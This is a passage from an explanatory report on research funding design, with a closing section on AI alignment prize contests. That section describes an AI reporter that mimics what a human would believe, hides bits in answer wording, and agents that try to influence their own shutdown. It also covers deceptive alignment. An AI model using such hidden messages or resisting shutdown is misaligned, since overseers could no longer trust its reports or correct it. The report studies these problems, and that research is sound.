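The Swedish result also seems to conflict with Myers's finding that winners move closer to the topic than losers do. Mancuso and Broström point out that Myers studied medical research and measured similarity using the subject headings that libraries use to index medical papers, while they compared ordinary text. They also had only 152 winning applications, so they could have missed a modest effect. Myers has better evidence on the effect of winning, because luck in institutes' budgets partly determined who won in his study. A grant therefore probably keeps people on a topic for a few years, at least in medicine, but most of them were probably already close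 to it.

### Who should name the topic

A funder could avoid paying researchers to change topics by letting them propose whatever they think is useful. The US Air Force tried this in 2018 in a programme of research grants for small firms. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the programme's new "open" calls with the conventional ones that ran alongside them. In a conventional call, the Air Force might ask for a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. Firms answering an open call could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

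Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant, and followed them for at least three years. They estimated the effect of winning from the jump in outcomes at the cutoff for each call. Both kinds of proposal went through the same judging process, sometimes with the same judges.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open call | Effect of winning a conventional call |
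|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 11 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | About 12 points more likely | No effect |
| Any patent | 9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Unusually original patent | 7 points more likely | No effect |
| Further grants from small-business research programmes | No effect | More likely, but only weakly significant |

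This is striking because a first conventional award was worth about $150,000 and an open one only $50,000. Open calls attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so differences between the applicants might explain the result. Howell and colleagues tested this in several ways. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional call before trying an open one, winning the open call still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winning led to more patents when the call was vague enough to attract varied proposals. These tests make it unlikely that differences between applicants explain the whole result, though the benefit for venture capital was less certain in both.

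By specifying the product too early, the Air Force seems to have missed ideas it didn't know to ask for. A request for a better silver paint, for example, will not attract proposals for an aircraft that doesn't need any. Winners of conventional grants also had a reason to specialise in meeting the military's specifications and then apply for the next grant.

Naming a topic can still make sense for funders. Firms in the open programme often adapted something they were already developing for private customers, so the Air Force succeeded partly by finding existing work rather than by changing what firms studied. That doesn't help if nobody is working on the problem. The Air Force could also check whether some part of the military wanted to buy the result. Without a customer, an open call may just collect whatever applicants were already doing.

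In the energy study, ARPA-E shifted researchers' work more than general calls did, which appears to support naming the topic. But ARPA-E's battery programme set cost and performance targets and left the method open, while the Air Force's conventional calls nearly specified the product. For a vague problem, a sensible compromise is to describe the difficulty and give examples of what would help, but let applicants argue that the real difficulty lies elsewhere.

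### What happens after a recognition prize

A recognition prize can draw attention to a topic, though it doesn't pay anyone to work on it. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, comparing topics associated with a prize with others that had been growing in a similar way beforehand. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers and gained 37 per cent more new researchers than the others. Growth was greater when the prize came with money or honoured recent work.

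Matching on past growth removes the most obvious objection, that committees choose topics which are already booming. It doesn't account for what committees know about a topic's prospects. Two topics might each produce 50 papers a year, but in one of them somebody has just found a method that works. Experts would notice this before the number of papers changed, and the topic would probably have grown without a prize. The effect is larger for recent work, which could be because prizes draw attention to new ideas or because committees are good at spotting them. Some of the new researchers may also have just given their existing work a fashionable label.

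Prizes can change what their winners study. Mathematicians can't win the Fields Medal after about age 40, so most medallists have long careers ahead of them. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates before the award, but the medallists published less afterward. They had started to explore unfamiliar subjects, which left less time for writing papers.

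Advocates of long grants hope for this kind of exploration. But the medal also brings invitations and other distractions, and winners could be publishing fewer papers for either reason. Winners of other prizes have responded differently. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (Szymanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Nobel laureates change their research more than their peers do, and that their citations dip after the prize but recover within four years. Winners of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics published more than before. A funder therefore can't count on a prize to make people explore, and a prize would directly affect only a few people.

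### When a change of topic is progress

Researchers who change subjects produce less while they learn the new one. Suppose a scientist's work on her old topic is worth one unit a year. She spends two years learning a new topic and produces nothing, then does work worth 1.5 units a year. She has lost two units and gains an extra half a unit a year, so she needs another four years to make up the loss, which is six years after the switch. If she drifts back after four or five years, as the NIH's grant winners tended to, her work will have been worth less in total than if she had stayed. A funder that wants people to change direction should probably plan to support them for longer than that.

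For a vague problem, the 1.5 figure is unknown and could be less than one. Papers can match the wording of a funding call more closely even though the call misdescribes the problem. Researchers may also move to the easiest part of the topic, which would count as a success in every study that measures similarity. A scientist who leaves a topic because she has shown that its main method can't work may have contributed more than one who stays. Judging whether a change was progress therefore requires evidence of what the new work achieved, such as whether other people could use it or whether it ruled out a popular approach.

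*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), describes a study of funders in Norway and Switzerland. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but across everything the grant holders published, their interests shifted only gradually, and about as much as those of researchers with ordinary grants. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found something similar in European and American health research, where funders' priorities changed project descriptions more than the resulting papers. Both results would be expected if researchers were relabelling their existing work, although they might also have planned to change and found it too hard.

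When political pressure discourages a topic, it is similarly hard to tell whether researchers drop it or only mention it less. In early 2025, journalists reported that US agencies were screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "women". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined how researchers reacted, using about 28,000 economics papers. At universities that relied heavily on federal money, the share of papers using a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points compared with other American universities. About half of the fall came from papers that a language model classified as having these topics as their main question rather than a passing mention.

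This suggests that economists changed their subjects as well as their wording. But Rohner and colleagues identified these papers by flagged words, so the count would also fall if economists still studied women's pay but avoided those words. They also searched the papers' full text, which is harder to disguise than an abstract, and found changes in the same direction, but most of these estimates were imprecise.

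A funder could collect better evidence by planning the study before it announces a call for proposals. It would ask a sample of researchers in the field, including people unlikely to apply, to submit a short description of what they expected to study over the next three years. Five years later, it would gather everything they had published, whether or not the papers acknowledged the grant. It would have someone remove the call's vocabulary from the papers, and experts who didn't know who had won would then record each paper's question, methods and data.

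If winners gave their work new titles but kept the questions and methods in their deposited plans, they had only relabelled it. If they took up new questions and stopped publishing on the old ones, they had changed what they studied, and comparing them with rejected applicants would help show whether the grant was the reason. The funder would also need lists of new doctoral students and records of what it paid per researcher, because papers by people already in the field would not reveal newcomers or higher salaries.

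## Do larger grants buy better research?

Once a funder has found people willing to work on a problem, it has to decide how to divide the money among them. Many small grants may achieve more than a few large ones because returns diminish. A laboratory's second million dollars may add less than its first, since its leader pursues her best idea first and has less time for each new assistant. But some research, such as astronomy that requires a new telescope, may produce little unless a project gets enough money, which favours fewer, larger grants.

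### One grant of $4 million or four of $1 million

Suppose a grant of $g$ million dollars produces $\sqrt{g}$ units of good research. One grant of $4 million then produces 2 units, while four grants of $1 million produce 4 in total. But if a project needs more than $1 million, and no more than $4 million, to produce anything, the four small grants produce nothing and the single large one is better.

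More often, a researcher has to spend part of the grant on equipment and recruitment before learning anything. If this set-up cost is $F$ million, a grant of $g$ million might produce $\sqrt{g-F}$ units. The table shows what a funder would then get for $4 million.

| Set-up cost of each project | One grant of $4 million | Two of $2 million | Four of $1 million | Eight of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
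| None | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| $250,000 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| $500,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| $1 million | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The best grant in this model is twice the set-up cost. If output is instead $(g-F)^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the best size is $F/(1-a)$. Returns diminish more slowly when $a$ is higher, and at $a = 0.8$ the best grant is five times the set-up cost.

Somebody has to write an application for even the cheapest project, which is a reason not to make grants as small as possible, despite what the first row suggests. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for New Zealand grants worth about US$100,000. The form was only six pages long, and the median applicant spent ten days on it.

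The model also assumes that the funder never runs out of good researchers, but in a speciality with three able people, the eighth grant may achieve very little. Also, nobody knows $F$ for a vague problem. For example, developing a better test of whether an AI system is honest might take one thoughtful person with a laptop or a team that can train large models.

### Grant size, team size and output

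*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews studies of how research performance varies with grant size. Many of these studies found that performance levels off or rises more slowly than funding. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) found the same for researchers in Quebec. But according to a Research Professional News article about a review of this literature, the results are not clear-cut and many of the studies have flaws.

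Selection could bias these studies in either direction. Funders tend to give the most money to the people with the best records, which should make large grants look better than they are, so finding diminishing returns anyway is fairly strong evidence that they are real. But people also ask for large grants because their experiments are expensive, and an expensive field will produce fewer papers per dollar however its funders divide the money.

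Laboratories' other income can also distort comparisons of output per grant dollar. Suppose two laboratories each have $1 million from elsewhere, and one gets a grant of $250,000 while the other gets $3 million. By the square-root rule, they produce 1.12 and 2 units. Dividing each laboratory's total output by its grant makes the small grant look nearly seven times as productive per dollar. But each laboratory would have produced 1 unit without its grant, so the small grant added only about 1.4 times as much output per dollar as the large one.

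Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, measured the direction of research more directly, by counting how often keywords from emerging topics in the life sciences and medicine appeared in Japanese grant holders' papers before and after the award. Researchers with larger grants tended to produce more of these keywords, but the smallest grants produced the most per yen. Comparing researchers with their own past removes some of the selection effect, though funders may still give large grants to people whose subjects are about to become popular. Keywords can also become popular even if the research that uses them is poor.

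Small teams seem to do more work that changes the direction of research. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) cites a study of tens of millions of papers, patents and software products (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). In that study, small teams produced more disruptive work, which later authors cite without citing its sources, while large teams mostly developed existing ideas.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the difference remained when they followed the same person from one team to another, so it probably isn't explained entirely by people with unusual ideas preferring small teams. The same person might still choose a small team for a speculative idea and a large one for a project that is ready to expand. The measure may also be slightly biased against large teams, because a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it. Team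 size is also only a rough guide to funding, since two theorists and two people running an expensive instrument both count as a team of two.

### What professors would do with a windfall

Myers and Tham avoided the selection problem by asking people about imaginary grants. They emailed about 132,000 professors at large American research universities and analysed 4,175 replies. The response rate was only about 3 per cent, but the professors who replied had similar funding and publications to those who didn't. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. They then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

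The table converts Myers and Tham's estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's amount or length.

| Change | Professors who chose it | Twice the money | Twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | 1.8 points more | 1.2 points more* |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | 1.2 points more* | 0.8 points more* |
| Work faster | 36% | 1.7 points fewer | 3.9 points fewer |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | 1.1 points fewer* | 0.6 points more* |
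| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | 0.2 points fewer* | 1.2 points more* |

*Not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Larger grants pushed people towards expanding what they were already doing, and perhaps away from new subjects. Myers and Tham suggest that a new subject needs specialists who are hard to find, so a researcher can sensibly spend a little on exploring it but not a lot. Large grants don't necessarily reduce exploration, though, because everyone had to pick exactly two changes. A professor with $2 million who picked expansion might still spend more on new subjects than one with $100,000 who picked exploration.

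Longer grants made people less concerned with speed, which may be a benefit, given the rushed protein structures. On average they didn't make people noticeably more willing to take risks, although Manso's theory suggests they would. But the effect of doubling a grant's length on willingness to take risks was about seven percentage points larger for tenured professors than for others. An untenured professor who faces a tenure decision in three years may not care whether her grant lasts five years or eight. This may help explain why long grants appeared to work so well for the Howard Hughes investigators, who were already distinguished scientists and did seem to take more risks.

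In a second question, professors compared two grants and said how much money the longer one would have to provide to be equally attractive. The average professor would give up only about $57,000, or 7 per cent of the average grant, for an extra year. Professors who were more averse to risk cared relatively more about the length of the grant. A funder that offers long but modest grants to encourage boldness may therefore attract cautious people.

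These findings all rest on what professors said they would do, and professors may overstate their willingness to take risks. The effects are also small. Funders usually adjust their grants by about 15 to 30 per cent, which would change the choices of only one or two professors in a hundred. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than what the winners do.

### Winning a grant by lottery

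Comparing winners and losers of the Health Research Council of New Zealand's grant lottery tests the effect of a real grant. An anonymous proposal enters the draw only if at least two members of a three-person panel judge it viable and "potentially transformative". According to HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford whose members worked on the study, Barnett and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations.

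This doesn't show that the grants were useless, because the plausible range for publications runs from 33 per cent fewer to 39 per cent more. An earlier study, *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015), compared researchers funded by New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which chooses its winners by merit, with other applicants. Scoop's *Evaluation of Marsden Fund shows Scientific Output Increased* reports that winning teams published 6 to 12 per cent more papers, which is well within the lottery study's range. The lottery study would have needed roughly 2,600 researchers to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase.

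Reaching that number would take decades, partly because the panels are strict. Liu and colleagues list 394 applications between 2013 and 2019, of which the panels rejected 308. Only 30 lost the draw, and none did in 2016 or 2018, because the council could afford to fund every application the panels had passed.

Much larger grants also seem to add few papers. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) examined two decades of applications to the NIH and estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million led to one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Losers may well have found money elsewhere, in which case the study measured the effect of having a bit more money rather than having any. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found no significant difference in publications or citations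 between similar winners and losers of early-career awards, but winners went on to raise much more research money. If this is typical, many researchers have large grants partly because they won a smaller one years before.

### European grants and new combinations of ideas

Papers and citations may be the wrong things to count if large grants are meant to let people try something new. The European Research Council (ERC) gives individual researchers an average of €2 million over five years. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied about 10,000 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They called a researcher's work highly novel if at least one of her papers was in the top 1 per cent of its field for citing journals that nobody had cited together before. They then compared how winners and losers changed between the five years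 before they applied and the five years after.

Winning made no detectable difference to the novelty of established scientists' work, but it increased novelty among researchers within about 12 years of their doctorates. Suppose an early-career applicant starts with a 14 per cent chance of producing a highly novel paper, the average for the whole sample. The estimates imply that her chance would rise to about 17 per cent if she won and fall to about 11 per cent if she reached the final round and lost. Slightly more than half of the gap between winners and losing finalists therefore comes from the fall in the losers' chances.

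The ERC penalized applicants with highly novel records, which may have encouraged that retreat. The published version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), finds that the penalty fell mostly on early-career applicants outside the top institutions. A funder could therefore pay for more novelty among the applicants it funds while discouraging it in the much larger group it rejects.

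The benefit for young winners is also rather fragile. It disappeared when Veugelers and colleagues counted the top 5 per cent of papers instead of the top 1 per cent, and it wasn't significant in the life sciences.

Job security may explain why a real grant helped only early-career researchers, while a longer imaginary grant made only tenured professors bolder. An ERC grant can help a young scientist get a permanent job, but nobody would have expected an imaginary one to do that. Established scientists already have secure jobs and usually other sources of money. If this explanation is right, job security may have helped the early-career researchers more than the €2 million did, and a cheaper award that guaranteed a position might work as well.

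Winning an ERC grant had no detectable effect on whether researchers produced a paper in the most-cited 1 per cent. Defenders of the ERC, writing in Science|Business, reply that its grantees are strongly overrepresented among highly cited authors and have won Nobel Prizes, but that may only be because the ERC picks researchers who were already strong. Another study, summarised by the labour economics institute IZA, found that the highest-ranked winners gained in output, citations and later funding, but that winners near the cutoff, where the comparison with unsuccessful applicants is fairer, had no significant gain.

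None of this compares large grants with small ones. A funder deciding between one ERC-sized grant and ten smaller ones needs to know what the ten would have achieved.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research programmes, each supposed to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. In 2009 he had said this could happen within ten years. The project was also supposed to help explain brain diseases and inspire new kinds of computer.

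The goal sounded definite but was very hard to check, because neuroscientists didn't agree on how much detail a simulation needed or what it would have to do to count as a brain. Many thought that nobody knew enough to build one, and that a simulation assembled from incomplete data wouldn't explain how people think.

In July 2014, less than a year after the project began, neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter that hundreds eventually signed. They complained that the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission reformed it. The immediate cause was a plan that dropped cognitive research from the core of the project. Some of the critics stood to lose money, but a mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its small executive board, brought back cognitive research, and put much more effort into tools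 that other scientists could use.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million. Researchers had produced detailed three-dimensional maps of the brain, simulation software, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and computing, but they hadn't simulated a human brain. The project's leaders regarded the maps and the platform as major achievements, while Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who had criticised the project from early on, thought its research was still fragmented.

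The same money would have paid for about 300 ERC grants of average size. Nobody can say whether these would have achieved more, but the case fits the set-up-cost model quite well. The parts that lasted were a brain atlas and a computing platform, which are expensive to start, useful to many people, and fairly easy to specify. There was no agreed method for studying how a brain produces thought, and a very large grant committed hundreds of people to one approach before smaller studies had shown that it was promising. The grant's size also made the mistake harder to ignore, because other neuroscientists had good reason to fight over a project that might shape their field for ten years.

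### Starting small

On a vague problem, a funder can use small grants to find out where a large one would be useful. Suppose there are four approaches, only one of which works, and the funder has $4 million. By the square-root rule, spending it all on one approach chosen at random produces an expected 0.5 units, and dividing it equally produces 1. If a $250,000 study can show whether an approach works, the funder could test all four for $1 million and spend the remaining $3 million on the one that works, producing 1.7 units.

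This depends on recognising the right approach. If the small studies identified it less than about 58 per cent of the time, the funder would do better to divide the money equally among all four approaches. A large grant to a single approach makes most sense when the researchers can name something they need that can't be divided, such as an instrument, a dataset or a team whose members must work together, and earlier work gives independent experts reason to think it will help.

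A funder could test whether larger grants buy better research by assigning grant sizes by lottery. It would ask every applicant for two plans, one for $500,000 and one for $2 million. From the applicants whose plans were both good enough, it would draw 50 to receive the large grant and 200 to receive the small one. Each group would cost $100 million, so the funder could compare their total achievements. It would also record each researcher's other income, and ask experts who didn't know the size of the grants to judge the work after ten years. If returns diminish as in the square-root example, the small grants should produce twice as much in total. Large grants would be the better choice only if each achieved more than four times as much as a small one.

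One such trial might not settle the question, because a few exceptional results could decide the outcome. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment too expensive for their own study, but a large public funder would be spending the money anyway. The funder could also learn from the paired plans before the draw. If most applicants planned to use the extra $1.5 million to hire more people for the same project, the funder would have little reason to think that the work had a minimum scale.

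## What prizes for AI alignment research produced

Between 2017 and 2023, five contests paid people for work on AI alignment or on how dangerous advanced AI might be. They attracted about 650 entries and paid out about $680,000, roughly a third of an average European Research Council grant. That is too little money to reasonably expect a solution to alignment, so it is fairer to judge the contests by what else they produced.

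| Contest | What the judges wanted | Entries | Prizes | Paid out | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (2017–2019) | The best recent work on alignment | 99, over four rounds | 17 | $60,000 | Essays and research agendas |
| ELK prize (2022) | A training method that survives every known counterexample | 197 | 32, and 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | A list of approaches and the objections to them |
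| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–2023) | An important task that larger language models do worse | 99, over two rounds | 11 | $55,000 | Test questions that researchers still used in 2025 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–2023) | Progress on either of two named problems | 118 | 7, and 5 honourable mentions | $66,000 | Impossibility results and a way to automate tests |
| AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | Arguments that could change the funder's views | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | Essays, mostly sceptical of the funder's worries |

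### The AI Alignment Prize

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the AI Alignment Prize and ran it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. After the first round, they declared it a success in *From Announcement* and gave six winners a total of $15,000, three times what they had planned, but people then stopped entering. The figures for each round come from LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest.

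| Round | Entries | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) ended the prize because participation was slowing. If people had entered mainly for the money, the lack of competition should have brought them back. When readers asked why they didn't offer more, Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that a prize ten times as large would mostly attract bad entries. He thought prestige mattered more, but a contest loses prestige as it gets fewer entries. He also admitted that working on a project that didn't grow wasn't fun.

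Entrants differed on whether the prize had changed what they did. One said that an essay setting out a research agenda would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come much later. Another had considered writing more but didn't. A third lost interest because the winners increasingly seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. These comments come from a few people who chose to reply, so they can't show which experience was typical.

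One commenter objected that a year was too short a trial. People plan a six-month project around a prize only if they trust it will still exist when they finish, and this one announced its rounds one at a time. That seems right, so the falling numbers are weak evidence against a prize with guaranteed funding for several years. Slepnev instead concluded from the discussion that beginners need small, gradual rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

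### The ELK prize

Christiano later helped write a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which was the basis for a larger contest. In the problem it describes, an AI model called the predictor watches a diamond in a vault through cameras and predicts what they will show next. A robber might take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The predictor may have detected the theft, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

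Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state indicates is true, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people most need the direct translator's answer. The human simulator may also be simpler, in which case ordinary training would tend to produce it.

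Entrants had to propose a way of training the reporter that would produce the direct translator. The judges then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method would produce the human simulator instead. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples the centre already had. A proposal earned $5,000 if breaking it required a new counterexample. It could earn $50,000 if the centre hadn't considered it before and it either was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

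The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how the main proposals fared. One line of attack went through three stages:

1. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. If two situations produce identical video, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator may not. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video. The best of these proposals got an honourable mention.
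2. Others proposed rewarding only useful variation. A second AI model would try to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers. But a reporter can hide information in its wording. If there are eight ways of phrasing "yes", each answer can carry three bits of hidden information, whether or not the diamond is there. This also earned only an honourable mention.
3. Entrants then limited the reporter to short, fixed answers and required all its answers to be consistent. The judges replied that it could still hide a message in details that the video doesn't settle. If someone may have tampered with the cameras, many stories fit what they show, and the choice of story can carry the message. The centre wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. Because the objection needed that extra assumption, these proposals won prizes.

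This is a good way to judge work on a vague problem, because a rejected entrant gets a specific reason and can dispute it. After the results came out, one entrant argued that the hidden-message objection didn't apply to his proposal. The centre conceded that it might have misunderstood him and called his version more promising than the ones the objection defeats. It also acknowledged that it had made fuzzy judgments, that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes.

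This way of judging has two weaknesses. A proposal may survive only because the judges failed to think of a case where it breaks. The centre also wanted proposals that would work in the worst case, so it rejected some for failing in situations that may never arise. It could therefore reject a proposal that would work on every AI system people actually build. Being too strict is probably still better than being too lenient, because false acceptances do a lot of damage when few entries are sound.

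The contest didn't produce a solution. Nobody earned the full $50,000, the largest prizes were $20,000, and the centre had an objection to every main family of proposals. The centre did get some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples it hadn't thought of, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. The entries also converged more than it had expected, with fewer than 20 families covering about 90 per cent of the submissions. The 197 proposals therefore amounted to far fewer independent attempts, which weakens one of the main arguments for letting anyone enter.

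The Alignment Research Center later described formalising the presumption of independence as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. To presume independence is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. None of the prizewinning families of proposals was about this problem. The contest may still have helped by making the other approaches look less promising, though the centre already had objections to most of them.

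### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people for finding tasks where this scaling makes them worse, because such tasks might reveal that training encourages the wrong behaviour. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported the prize with $49,500.

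*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) explains the rules. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, graphs of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models did on them, and an argument that the task was important. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with questions that confused only GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from the winning tasks, because an entrant could otherwise have made larger models look worse by labelling correct answers as incorrect.

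In one winning task, models had to complete a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". In another, models had to choose what a beagle is *not* a type of, and larger models more often chose "dog".

The organisers gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded none of the five second prizes of $20,000 each or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because entrants hadn't shown convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. Entrants could meet the part of the criterion that a computer could check, but not the part that depended on judgement. Perhaps no dramatic example existed at the time, or people concentrated on the part they could test themselves.

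Even the checkable part had flaws. A reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* pointed out that the right answer to every question in one winning logic task seemed to be "yes", which would let a model get full marks by always answering "yes".

Larger models soon changed the results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. Putting a single solved example in the prompt stopped the decline on those four tasks where it had kept getting worse.

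Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that a model can do instead of the intended one. A small model answers the beagle question at random. A medium-sized one can identify a beagle but answers as if the "not" were missing, so it does worse than chance. A large enough model takes the "not" into account. But performance often didn't recover fully. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones, and GPT-4 did poorly on the famous quotations.

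The prizewinners had met the organisers' criterion, but it covered only the models that existed then. People learned that a trend across today's models may reverse in later ones, which is arguably more useful than the original claim. Researchers have also kept using the tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. That experiment varied how long the models reasoned, so it doesn't show whether larger models still do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses two of the tasks to explain inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites the contest as earlier work and reports a similar pattern in 7.7 per cent of the standard benchmark problems it examined. Of the five contests, this one has the clearest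 evidence of later use, and its prizes cost only $55,000.

### Rewarding partial progress

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, or how to design a useful system that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to cause or prevent that order. The organisers would have preferred precise criteria but thought nobody had defined either problem well enough to write them.

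The judges, whose comments appear in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, mostly rewarded work that improved understanding of alignment problems. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a framework describing how systems learn goals that merely correlate with the intended one, although the judge John Wentworth didn't find the proposal particularly promising. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for proving that under certain conditions more useful agents will try to influence their own shutdown in more situations. He also proposed a way to violate one of those conditions.

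Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable conditions conflict:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the system prefers the one with the higher expected value.
- If one action is better than another when shutdown happens, and also better when it doesn't, the system prefers it. This stops it from paying to change the chance of shutdown.

An invented example with four actions shows the conflict.

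| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shutdown happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2.0 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| D | 10% | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |

The second condition makes the system prefer B to A and D to C, and the first makes it prefer A to D and C to B. The system's preferences therefore form a circle, because it prefers B to A, A to D, D to C, and C to B. Any solution to the shutdown problem has to give up one of the conditions or accept circular preferences.

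Judges could check this proof even if they couldn't say what a full solution would look like. A contest on a vague problem can therefore pay for definite results about it, if entrants find any. The judges still have to decide whether a result matters. Nate Soares, who assessed Snyder's entry, expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals.

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest had an even less definite goal. It asked for new considerations that might affect the funder's views about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Open Philanthropy paid six winners a total of $225,000. Judging by their titles, most of the winning entries argued that the risk was smaller or further away than the funder thought. One entry argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years, and another that deceptive alignment, in which a system only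 pretends to share its developers' goals, was less than 1 per cent likely by default.

The judges deserve credit for paying people who disagreed with them. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft explains that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. But he doesn't report that any entry changed the funder's mind. He also announced a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which he called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Nobody had entered that work in the contest, and Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute.

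A funder that runs a contest to change its own mind could publish its probabilities before the contest and again a year later, and note which entries changed them. Readers could then judge whether the contest achieved its stated purpose.

### Finding people and spreading problems

The Alignment Research Center also wanted its contest to help people understand ELK well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, a member of its board, used *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* to invite newcomers to join him in entering. He had read an introduction to neural networks but never written the code for one, and he estimated that his proposals took 20 to 30 hours. The centre's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that his proposals would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. Newcomers could evidently catch up with the centre's thinking quite fast, either because it had explained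 the problem well or because nobody had made much progress.

Several winners continued in the field, but this doesn't show that the prizes recruited them. Ruthenis won an ELK prize before his AI Alignment Award. Abram Demski also won an ELK prize, but he had already shared a first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. David Dalrymple, who later directed Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, received $5,000 for a proposal he had made before the ELK contest opened. The centre also held a hiring round in early 2022, so someone who entered the contest and then joined its staff might have applied without the contest.

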